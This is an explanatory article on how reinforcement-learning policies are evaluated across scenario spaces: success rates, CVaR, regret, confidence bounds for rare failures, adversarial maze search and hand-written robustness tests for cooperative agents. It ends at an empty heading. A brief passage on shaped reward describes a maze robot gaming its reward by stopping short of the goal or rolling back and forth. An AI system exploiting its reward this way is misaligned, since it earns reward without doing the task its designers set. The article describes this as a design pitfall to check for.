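# Can one reinforcement-learning policy solve every scenario in a benchmark, and what does average reward miss?

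## What does it mean for one policy to solve every scenario?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari video games, and programs that control simulated and real robots. They usually evaluate a trained program by running it many times, often in varied settings, and reporting its mean score. A program with a high mean score may still fail in some of those settings, and whether it does depends partly on what counts as failure.

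A small wheeled robot that has to cross a maze is an *agent*, and the maze is its *environment*. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as distance readings from a laser scanner and the direction of the goal, and picks an action, such as turning or driving forward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to get from observation to action, nowadays usually a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time. Sutton and Barto give trips through a maze as an example in *Reinforcement Learning*.

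The designer also defines a *reward*, which here is 1 at the step when the robot reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the total reward over one episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that arrives at step 20 gets a return of 0.82, and one that arrives at step 60 gets 0.55. A long maze therefore adds less to the average return than a short one, even if the robot makes no mistakes in either. This is one reason to count successes as well. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) recorded the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a stated goal in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because that figure does not depend on how the designer shaped the reward.

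### From one maze to a family of mazes

Write $\theta$ for everything that distinguishes one maze from another: the walls, the start, the goal. Each value of $\theta$ is a *scenario* (many papers say "level", "context" or "task"). The set $\Theta$ of all the mazes that a benchmark can produce, with the probability $p(\theta)$ of each, is the *scenario space*. The usual objective is the expected return over that distribution:

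$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[V(\pi,\theta)\right], \qquad V(\pi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \theta\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the policy's average return in one particular maze. The inner average is over chance within the maze (wheel slip, sensor noise and randomness in the policy's choices), and the outer average is over mazes.

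The same $\pi$ has to handle every $\theta$, and the robot does not have to be told which maze it is in. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) explicitly required its policy to perform well without knowing the parameters that set the simulated physics. In the framework of *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), $\theta$ stays the same throughout an episode and the policy may use everything it has observed so far, so the robot can in principle work out what sort of maze it is in and adjust.

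### Five summaries of ten mazes

The table below gives invented success rates for three policies on ten equally likely mazes. There is no discounting, so a policy's expected return on each maze equals its success rate there.

| Maze | Uneven policy | All-or-nothing policy | Unsteady policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 7 | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 9 | 15% | 0% | 80% |
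| 10 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| **Average** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Share solved (success rate of 90% or more)** | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| **Worst case** | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| **CVaR at 20%** | 7.5% | 0% | 80% |
| **Largest regret (if every maze has a sure solution)** | 100 points | 100 points | 20 points |

For the uneven policy the ten rates add up to 800, hence an average of 80%. The other two policies have the same average.

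The *share of scenarios solved* depends on the minimum success rate for counting a scenario as solved, and the choice of minimum can reverse a ranking. The unsteady policy solves none of the ten mazes at 90% but all ten at 75%, where each of the other policies solves eight. No minimum has to be chosen when neither the policy nor the maze involves chance, because one episode shows whether the policy solves the maze. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test close to this kind, with one episode on each of 1,000 uniformly sampled valid grid layouts and no randomness in the policy's choices. The method PATH solved nearly all of them.

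*Worst-case performance* is a policy's result on the maze where it does worst. When there are too many mazes to test them all, only a sample is tested. The lowest true success rate in the sample can't be below the true minimum over all mazes, so a sampled worst case tends to make the policy look better than it is. Worst-case performance also can't rank policies if some mazes have no solution, because every policy scores 0 on those mazes.

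*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. One ranks the mazes by how well the policy does on each, keeps the worst $\alpha$ per cent, and averages over those. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $X$ is, for present purposes, the policy's expected return on a random scenario and $q_\alpha(X)$ is the value that cuts off the worst fraction $\alpha$. (The formula presumes no ties at the cut-off; with ties one takes just enough scenarios to make up the fraction.) At $\alpha = 100\%$ the CVaR is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the minimum. For the uneven policy, the worst 20% means mazes 9 and 10, so the CVaR is (15 + 0) / 2 = 7.5%. Over the worst half of the mazes it is 60%.

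To measure CVaR, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, sampled 10,000 solvable scenarios, ran the policy for ten episodes on each, selected the worst $\alpha$ per cent, and ran the policy on those again before averaging. The rerun is needed because some scenarios land in the worst group through bad luck. A policy with a true success rate of 80% on every maze will, by chance, succeed five times or fewer out of ten on about 3% of them. Without the rerun, the "worst 1%" would appear to have success rates of 50% or less, even though those mazes are no harder than the others.

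*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable return on a scenario and the policy's return, $V(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$, where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for scenario $\theta$. Suppose that walls completely enclose the goal in maze 10. The uneven policy's worst case is still 0%, but its regret in maze 10 is now zero, because no policy could have done better. Its largest regret is now 85 points, in maze 9. Calculating regret requires knowing how well the best policy would do on each scenario, which is feasible only in simple tasks, so researchers use approximations.

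Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace three of these summaries to older rules for deciding under ignorance. Averaging over a uniform distribution follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximising the worst case is Wald's maximin rule, and minimising the largest regret is Savage's. They also prove that the policy with the smallest maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so. The proof assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the spread of returns within each class is smaller than the gap between the classes. A policy that fails a solvable scenario then has a regret there at least as large as the gap, whereas a policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret larger than the spread within a class.

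The guarantee depends on both assumptions. Discounting can violate the assumption about the spread. If the quickest maze takes 20 steps and the slowest 300, successful returns at $\gamma = 0.99$ range from 0.82 down to 0.05. The gap between the slowest success and a failure (0.05) is then much smaller than the spread among successes (0.77), so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that a universal solver exists, which is unknown for any given benchmark until somebody finds one.

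We can fairly say that a policy solves every scenario if its success rate reaches a stated threshold on each scenario that at least one policy can solve. An average success rate below 100% does not establish this unless we also know how the failures are distributed across scenarios.

### Always failing some mazes, sometimes failing all of them

The all-or-nothing policy and the unsteady policy each fail one episode in five, but in different ways. The all-or-nothing policy never gets through mazes 9 and 10, so more attempts will not help. This may be because both mazes require the robot to back out of a dead end and it has never learned to reverse. The unsteady policy can cross any of the mazes but sometimes clips a wall. If its attempts are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of failing a maze three times in a row, but only about an 11% chance of crossing all ten mazes with one try at each.

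Reliably telling the two patterns apart takes repeated runs on the same maze, because with one run per maze either policy will typically show about eight successes and two failures. Rutherford and colleagues measure how inconsistent a policy is on one scenario by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate there. This quantity is zero when $p$ is 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. For a policy with an average success rate of 80%, the variance of the outcome over all episodes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is exactly the sum of the mean of $p(1-p)$ (the variance within mazes) and the variance of $p$ between mazes. The unsteady policy has all 0.16 within mazes, and the all-or-nothing policy has all of it between them. The uneven policy has about 0.03 within and 0.13 between, so it fails mostly on particular mazes.

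CVaR separates the patterns only if one ranks scenarios rather than episodes. All three policies in the table fail 20% of their episodes, so the mean over the worst 20% of episodes is zero for each of them, which hides the unsteady policy's advantage on its worst mazes. Some work does rank episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues define their objective over the worst settings of the simulator, but their algorithm approximates it by training on the worst individual episodes. Greenberg and colleagues instead rank whole tasks by the average return on each.

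### Mazes the robot has not met

Nothing so far depends on which mazes the robot trained in, but in practice a designer trains a policy on some scenarios and wants it to work on others. Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games, is a standard example. As Kirk and colleagues describe its protocol, the agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and is then tested on levels from the full distribution. The *generalisation gap* is the average return on the training scenarios minus the average return on the test scenarios. A robot that crosses 95% of its training mazes and 80% of new ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

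A small gap does not show that a policy is skilled. A robot that drives at random does equally badly in old and new mazes, so its gap is about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap only as a supplement to test performance. The gap is also a difference of two averages, so it misses whatever those averages leave out.

How different the new mazes are from the old ones matters at least as much. *Interpolation* means testing on scenarios whose parameters fall within the range covered in training, and *extrapolation* means testing outside it. Packer and colleagues built both into six simulated control tasks. In one, the agent keeps a pendulum upright. The default pendulum has length 1, and the interpolation test varies the length between 0.75 and 1.25 in both training and testing. The more extreme versions have lengths of 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation,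 a widely used training algorithm) and a simple feed-forward network, the mean success rate over the six tasks was 78% when training and testing both used the default settings, 71% in interpolation and 48% in extrapolation. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case, which they call combinatorial interpolation, where familiar values appear in a new combination. An example is a large maze with many walls, when the robot has trained only in small mazes with many walls and large mazes with few.

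Those success rates are from 2018, and training has improved since. But the near-perfect result for PATH covers only layouts inside the environment space. *Building2Building* (2026) also notes that most current generalisation benchmarks are video games or robotics tasks, so it remains unclear how far the gains carry over to other domains. One has to define the scenario space before asking whether a policy solves every scenario in it.

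### One policy or one algorithm

A benchmark score can also describe an algorithm instead of a policy. Procgen has 16 games, each its own family of scenarios, and Kirk and colleagues describe the aim as an algorithm that copes with every game. A researcher who follows the protocol trains a separate network from scratch on each game. A good score across Procgen is therefore evidence that the training recipe works widely, but it comes from 16 *specialists* and is not evidence about a *generalist*, a single policy meant for all the tasks. The 78% that Packer and colleagues found for PPO is likewise a mean over policies that each learned a single control task.

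Rajeswaran and colleagues trained separate policies for the hopper task with the torso mass set to 3, 6 or 9, and each became unstable at even slightly different masses. A single policy trained on masses spread around 6, with extra weight on the worst episodes, succeeded at nearly every mass they tried, with almost no loss of performance at any of them. This one policy covered a whole scenario space, but the space had only one dimension. When Packer and colleagues later applied the method to their six tasks, it raised PPO's interpolation score from 71% to 85%. Combined with the A2C training algorithm instead, it failed to produce a working policy on most of the tasks.

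## Why can a high average reward hide rare failures?

In the ten-maze example, a fifth of all episodes ended in failure, so anyone who ran a few dozen episodes would have seen some. Many failures that people worry about, such as a serious crash, may happen once in a thousand or a million episodes. The average can then look excellent for two reasons. A rare failure carries little weight in the average, even if we know its probability exactly. A test of ordinary length may also contain no failures, so the average it produces doesn't reflect them at all.

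### How little a rare failure weighs

Suppose policy A returns 0.90 in every scenario. Policy B returns 1 in 99.9% of scenarios and −10 in the remaining 0.1%. Their averages are

$$J(A) = 0.90, \qquad J(B) = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-10) = 0.989$$

so B wins. Over 1,000 episodes A falls short of a perfect score by 100 points, a little at a time, while B falls short by about 11 points, typically in one episode.

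How bad would the failure have to be for A to come out ahead? If B gets $-c$ when it fails, its average is $0.999 - 0.001c$, which drops below 0.90 only when $c$ exceeds 99. Each failure has to wipe out the return from 99 successes. More generally, if B fails with probability $p$ and A always returns $s$, the penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{1-s}{p} - 1$$

If failures are ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises from 99 to 999. So a designer who picks −10 because it looks large next to 1 is also deciding how many failures are acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

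With a penalty of 10, B's average equals A's when $p$ is 0.1/11, or about one failure in 110 episodes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends checking driving rewards in a similar way, by finding the odds at which a risky option and a safe one earn the same expected reward and comparing the implied risk tolerance with what people would accept.

A mean can also hide rare successes. According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two generative policies with similar mean reward can have very different chances of producing an exceptionally good attempt, which matters to anyone who can draw many attempts and keep the best. Averaging over tasks can likewise hide failures on individual tasks. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) finds that MBPO, an algorithm that trains partly on data from a learned model of the environment, can succeed on one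 task and fail on another that seems much like it. Its average gain over a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular task.

### Failures that never turn up in the test

So far we have assumed that the failure rate is known. In practice a tester has to estimate it from a finite number of episodes. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy fails in a random episode. It gets through one episode without failing with probability $1-p$, and through $N$ independent episodes with probability

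$$(1-p)^N$$

If a policy fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes on average, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of showing no failures.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough clean episodes that a policy with failure rate $p$ would manage such a run at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

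The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 episodes and the approximation gives 30,000. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and usually state it in reverse, saying that after $N$ trials with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/N$.

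| Episodes in the test | Chance of no failure if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no failure if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper 95% limit after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 0.01% |

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) say in *Beyond Expected Return* that policies are commonly evaluated over about 200 episodes. Policy B has an 82% chance of completing 200 episodes without a failure. Even then, the result would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1.5%, 15 times B's actual rate.

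A policy that never fails still gets an upper limit of 3% after 100 episodes because the test was short, so the limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators' guidance is for companies to use 3 divided by the number of trial patients when a side effect did not occur in the trials and was found only after the drug went on sale. This figure can overstate how common the side effect is.

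$3/p$ is the best case, because it assumes the policy never fails during the test. If it fails once, the tester needs about $4.7/p$ episodes in total to support the same claim, or about 47,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developers retrain the policy to fix the failure, the result is strictly speaking a new policy, and the tester has to start the count again from zero.

The most familiar application is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of test driving would show that such cars are reliable. American drivers at the time had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which is again $3/p$. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating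 the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 fatalities at the human rate. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only a few million miles, again assuming none occurred.

All this presumes independent episodes, and reinforcement-learning benchmarks often break that assumption. Suppose a benchmark has 200 fixed mazes, and neither the policy nor the mazes involve chance. Running the whole set 150 times gives 30,000 episodes, but each rerun repeats the first run exactly. The tester has 200 draws from the scenario space, and the upper limit is 1.5%, not 0.01%. (With randomness within each maze the reruns do tell us something, but only about these 200 mazes.)

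### When the reward or the scenarios are wrong

A long test can still mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. An agent that gets a reward only at the goal may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add *shaped* reward, which is a small reward for signs of progress. Say the maze robot can earn up to 0.9 in proportion to how much of the distance to the goal it covers, plus 0.1 for arriving. A robot that stops just short of the goal in every maze averages close to 0.9 and solves none of them. During training, its average reward might climb from 0.2 to 0.89 while its success rate stays at zero. If the designer rewards every move toward the goal but doesn't penalize moves away from it, the robot can earn more by rolling back and forth than by arriving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* includes loopholes like this in its list of sanity checks, and recommends defining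 the true reward separately from any shaping reward. An evaluator can then report the true reward, and the shaping reward can be used only for training.

Counting successes, as Packer and colleagues did, deals with reward shaping, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as success. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) compares two training methods on 12 simulated navigation tasks with wheeled, four-legged or humanoid robots. Safe-CRL, the method designed to avoid failure, had the longer mean survival time on all 12 tasks, but on five of them it had lower goal coverage than the method without such protection. An evaluator who recorded only goal coverage would have ranked the shorter-lived agent first on those five. The paper's term for this pattern is "unsustainable goal reaching".

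The choice of test scenarios can also hide failures. If the maze robot fails half the time on wet floors and never on dry ones, and 0.02% of the test mazes have wet floors, its failure rate in the test is 1 in 10,000. In a building where 5% of the floors are wet, the same policy would fail in 1 episode out of 40, which is 250 times as often. A run of 30,000 test episodes without a failure would have supported the claim of 1 in 10,000, but only for the test's mix of floors. If the test has no wet floors, running more episodes will not reveal the problem.

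### If the reward states the true cost of failure

A decision theorist could object that the weighting of failures is no reason to give up the average. If a failure really is only 11 points worse than a success, B is the better policy, as its higher average indicates, and over 1,000 episodes its users gain 89 points more than A's. If a failure is much worse than that, the designer should replace the −10 with a larger penalty. A theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s supports this objection. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks those gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. If the return is that utility, it already accounts for the dislike of risk, and an additional risk penalty would count it twice.

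This seems correct as an answer to the weighting problem. It also applies to the example that opens Flageat and colleagues' case against the expected return. One kitchen robot cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. A second robot always cooks a breakfast slightly worse than the first robot's best. Their expected returns are equal, but the user would probably prefer the second robot. If so, the returns don't reflect what the user wants. Burnt eggs should get a lower return, which would give the second robot the higher mean.

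Choosing the right penalty for a collision is difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, notes that the safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF contain no definition of safety that a designer could build into a reward function. The review describes one proposal in which the penalty grows with the car's speed at impact. This ranks collisions sensibly, but it doesn't determine how many minutes of saved travel time are worth one collision. Designers may also be tempted to choose the penalty for its effect on learning. Early in training a car crashes often, and if the penalty is very large, it may learn that standing still is safest. Lowering the penalty until the car moves helps training, but there is no reason the resulting penalty should reflect how bad a collision actually is.

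Suppose the designer correctly sets the penalty for a failure at 1,000. B's true average is then 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, far below A's 0.90. But if we test each policy for 1,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that B never fails, in which case its sample average is 1.00 and it ranks above A. Raising the penalty to a million would not help, because the penalty affects the sample average only if a failure occurs.

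Error bars do not make the comparison reliable either. A thousand identical returns have a standard deviation of zero, so B's confidence interval has no width. A bootstrap interval has the same problem, because it is made by resampling the observed returns, which include no failures. The true standard error of B's average is about 1.0, which is larger than the gap between the policies. It grows with the penalty for failure, so a test of fixed length estimates expected return less precisely when failures matter more. The objection does not solve this sampling problem, because expected-utility theory takes the probabilities as given.

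### Replacing the mean

Researchers have proposed several other summaries of a policy's returns. The table shows some of them for A and B, computed from the true distribution of returns.

| Summary of the returns | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.989 | B |
| Interquartile mean | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean minus median absolute deviation | 0.90 | 0.989 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.64 | A |
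| CVaR at 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 | A |
| CVaR at 1% | 0.90 | −0.10 | A |
| Worst case | 0.90 | −10 | A |

In a test of 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that every entry in B's column would be 1.00. These summaries differ in how they treat the failures in a sample, but none of them can detect a failure that did not occur in it.

Flageat and colleagues recommend a *lower confidence bound*:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - k\,\sigma_\pi$$

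Here $P_\pi$ is the mean return over the evaluation episodes, $\sigma_\pi$ is the dispersion of the returns, and $k$ is a weight that the user chooses according to how much unpredictability the application can tolerate. (The paper's symbol for $k$ is $\alpha$.) With $k = 0$ the measure equals the ordinary mean. Despite its name, the measure is not a confidence interval for the mean, and it does not move closer to the mean as more episodes are evaluated.

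In experiments that ran each trained policy 256 times on simulated walking robots, the choice of $k$ changed the ranking of algorithms. On a four-legged robot with noise in its starting state, the algorithm SAC had a mean return of 7,269, while evolution strategies, which improves a policy by randomly perturbing its parameters, had 5,306. At $k$ = 2,000 the order reversed, with 3,646 for SAC and 4,627 for evolution strategies, because SAC's returns varied more from episode to episode.

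For rare failures, however, the result depends on how one measures dispersion. Flageat and colleagues use the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance between each episode's return and the median return. More than half of B's returns are exactly 1, so its median absolute deviation is zero, and B stays ahead of A for every $k$. The measure also misses the burnt eggs if all superb breakfasts earn the same return, because 85% of the first robot's returns then equal the median and its dispersion is zero, like the steady robot's. Flageat and colleagues chose the measure because outliers hardly affect it. This helps when estimating typical spread from few episodes, but it is a drawback if the outliers are the failures. If we use the standard deviation instead, as they also do in their appendix, A overtakes B once $k$ exceeds about 0.26.

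In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure dispersion and risk separately. For dispersion they use the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which leaves out the tails. For risk they use CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. They apply both measures within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their finished policies ranked relatively poorly on both dispersion and risk. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

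That is good evidence that typical performance can be a poor guide to reliability. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because Chan and colleagues ran each finished policy on the robot tasks for only 30 episodes. The worst 10% of 30 episodes is three episodes, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would not appear in 97% of such tests. Their measures are still in use. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added them to its comparison of algorithms for epidemic control, where mean rewards were too similar to distinguish the algorithms. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) used the CVaR of finished policies to compare reward functions.

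Tail measures can also rank the same systems differently. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports both CVaR at 10% and the share of catastrophic episodes, defined as those with a mean alert level above 8. Of three versions of a network-defence system with different neural-network encoders, one had the best CVaR (−5,864, against −6,108 and −6,226) but also the most catastrophes (3.5% of episodes, against 1.0% and 1.5%). A version trained with a limit on operational cost had a much worse CVaR of −9,694 but no catastrophes in the test, though the $3/N$ limit applies to that zero too. The return and the alert level measure different things, so a designer has to decide which of them describes the failure to avoid.

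The *interquartile mean*, by contrast, pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for comparing algorithms when researchers can do only three to ten training runs per task. Discarding the highest scores limits the effect of outliers. On the Atari benchmark, for example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game, James Bond, which inflated their means. The median is also immune to such outliers, but it needs far more runs to give a stable result.

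The interquartile mean discards the lower tail by design. For policy B's episodes it is 1.00, and it would still be 1.00 if each failure lost a million points. In its intended use, a rare failure is diluted before the trimming, because each score is already an average. In the main case study by Agarwal and colleagues, each score averages 100 episodes. Trimming can also remove whole tasks. The benchmark in that study has 26 games, and if an algorithm does worst on the same six in every run, all its scores on those games are discarded, however low they are.

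Agarwal and colleagues recommend two other measures to supplement the interquartile mean: *performance profiles*, which plot the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, and the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a target such as human-level play. On Atari, algorithms ranked differently by optimality gap than by interquartile mean. They took this as a sign that newer algorithms had improved on average while apparently getting worse on games below human level. A performance profile over episodes would in principle show B's failures, but only as a dip from 100% to 99.9%, which is easy to miss on a plot. The optimality gap is itself an average, and with a target of 1 it gives B the better score, 0.011 against 0.10.

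The interquartile mean remains common even in studies that test for weak spots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it as the primary measure for agents playing modified Atari games. The procedure averages the results from each game's modified versions, then trims the pooled results. Averaging can therefore hide a modification that defeats the agent completely among easier versions of the same game, or trimming can remove it with the rest of the bottom quarter.

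## What do targeted tests find in agents with a high average reward?

Deliberately looking for rare failures can be much faster than waiting for random testing to find them. A program can search for layouts where the agent does badly, a person can devise awkward situations and put the agent in them, and in a competitive game a second agent can train solely to beat the first. These methods can show that the agent can fail, but not how often it will.

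### Searching for mazes that defeat an agent

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that had to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes, seen in first person. Reinforcement-learning agents had recently reached human-level average results on this task. The researchers optimised the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, rather than sampling more mazes. The agents could not find the goal even in some surprisingly simple mazes.

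A basic search of this kind starts with a batch of random mazes and runs the agent several times in each. It keeps the mazes with the lowest success rates, adds or removes a few walls, runs the agent again, and repeats. If the agent always succeeds in the first batch, the success rate can't distinguish between the mazes, so the search needs a finer score, such as the time taken to reach the goal. Testers can also train a second model to predict which scenarios the agent will fail, and start with those. At the end, the tester has to rerun the worst mazes, as when measuring CVaR.

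An agent that matches people on average can still fail in a simple maze, possibly because simple mazes are rare in training. Suppose a generator flips a coin at each of 40 positions to decide whether to put a wall there. Most of its mazes will have around 20 walls, and fewer than one in a million will have five or fewer. An agent trained on a few million of these mazes would have seen only a handful of nearly empty ones, and failing in all of them would hardly change its average reward. Ruderman and colleagues were looking for failures like this, caused by biases in the distribution of settings.

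A search can also find situations that would never occur in practice. The maze search limits this problem by staying within valid mazes, so each failure is a failure at the actual task. But a valid maze can still be very improbable. In the coin-flip example, each layout has a probability of about one in a trillion, so a failure in that layout alone would not matter. But if the agent fails whenever eight positions near the start have a certain arrangement of walls, it fails in 1 of every 256 mazes. A tester who finds a failing maze therefore needs to change the other walls and check whether the agent still fails.

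Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred between agents, even those with very different network architectures. The failures therefore probably come from something the agents share, such as the kind of maze they trained in, rather than from a quirk in one network's weights. A differently built backup agent may then fail in the same mazes as the first. These results don't show how often any of the agents would fail in ordinary mazes.

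### Hand-written tests in a cooking game

Searching for the worst case works less well when the scenario includes another player who is supposed to help. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, and put it in a dish. If we searched for the partner with whom the agent scores lowest, we would find one that blocks the serving counter for the whole game. No agent can earn points with that partner, so we would learn nothing about the agent being tested.

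Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore wrote their tests by hand, an idea they took from unit testing in software engineering. They had first tried pairing agents with real people, but the results were too noisy to be useful without huge samples. To write the tests, they listed unusual situations and turned each into a concrete starting position where a person could easily tell what the agent should do. They then watched trained agents play, and played alongside them while behaving oddly, to find more situations. The final suite has ten kinds of situation in three categories:

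| Category | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness (5 kinds) | A dish or onion that the agent needs is lying on the counter | Pick it up |
| Agent robustness (3 kinds) | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Agent robustness with memory (2 kinds) | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

The third category needs memory because a single snapshot of the kitchen doesn't show whether the partner has stopped playing or is about to move. Each test has several versions in which the cooks and objects start in slightly different places, since details that should be irrelevant can change a trained network's behaviour. The score is the share of successes over 50 runs.

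None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The suite is not unreasonably hard, though, because a planning program at its most capable settings scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the agent tests and 75% on the memory tests. The program lists the tasks that need doing, picks one and works out a route. It has almost no memory, so apparently an agent can pass many of the memory tests with almost no memory. If so, a good score on those tests is weak evidence that an agent has worked out what sort of partner it has.

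To compare these scores with average reward, Knott and colleagues measured a *validation reward*, the mean reward with 20 partners held out from training. Ten of these partners were networks trained to imitate human players, and ten were planners with human-like weaknesses. The clearest comparison is between two programs built as stand-ins for human players. The best imitator had a validation reward of 71.8, and a planner fitted to human play had 77.7, which is 8% higher. On the state tests, the imitator scored 21% and the planner 81%. The agent tests gave 45% and 74%, and the memory tests 29% and 53%. The small difference in reward does not show that the planner was almost four times as likely to cope with an unusual kitchen.

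The researchers also varied how they trained the reinforcement-learning agents. The training partner could be an imitator or a planner, and there could be one partner or a whole group. With *varied starts*, episodes began from positions that had come up in games between two people, instead of from the usual opening position. The effects, averaged over four kitchens, were as follows:

| Change in training | Hand-written tests | Validation reward |
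|---|---|---|
| Varied starts, with imitators as partners | Mostly higher | Unchanged |
| Varied starts, with planners as partners | Mostly higher | Lower |
| A group of imitators instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| A group of planners instead of one | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged or lower |
| One planner instead of one imitator | State tests higher, but only without varied starts; others similar or lower | About the same |
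| Ten imitators and ten planners instead of 20 imitators | About the same overall | Higher |
| A larger group of planners, up to 500 | Slowly higher | Slowly higher |

Varied starts generally made the agents better at handling unusual situations, but a designer who went by validation reward would have seen no reason to use them, and would have rejected them when the partners were planners. Varied starts may have lowered reward in that case because they leave an agent less training time on the positions that ordinary games pass through. By contrast, the mixed group's validation reward rose, most likely because the validation partners were also a mix, half imitators and half planners, but its test results changed little.

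These results did not hold in every kitchen. The mixed group's gain in reward came entirely from one kitchen with a narrow corridor, and in another, varied starts lowered the agent-test score of agents that trained with a planner. Knott and colleagues regard their conclusions about particular training methods as preliminary. The evidence is much stronger for their main claim, that the tests provide information the average reward does not.

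Hand-written tests can cover only what the tester thought of, and Knott and colleagues say that a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They also dropped situations that had no clear right answer, though a real kitchen has plenty of those. The suite doesn't measure how common each situation is, so a score of 65% does not mean that the agent will fail in 35% of games. By the rule of three, even 50 runs of a single situation without a failure only support the claim that its failure rate is below about 6%. These limits are a good reason to distrust a high score, but a low score still reveals faults, such as not stepping aside for a partner carrying soup.

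### Partners who stop helping

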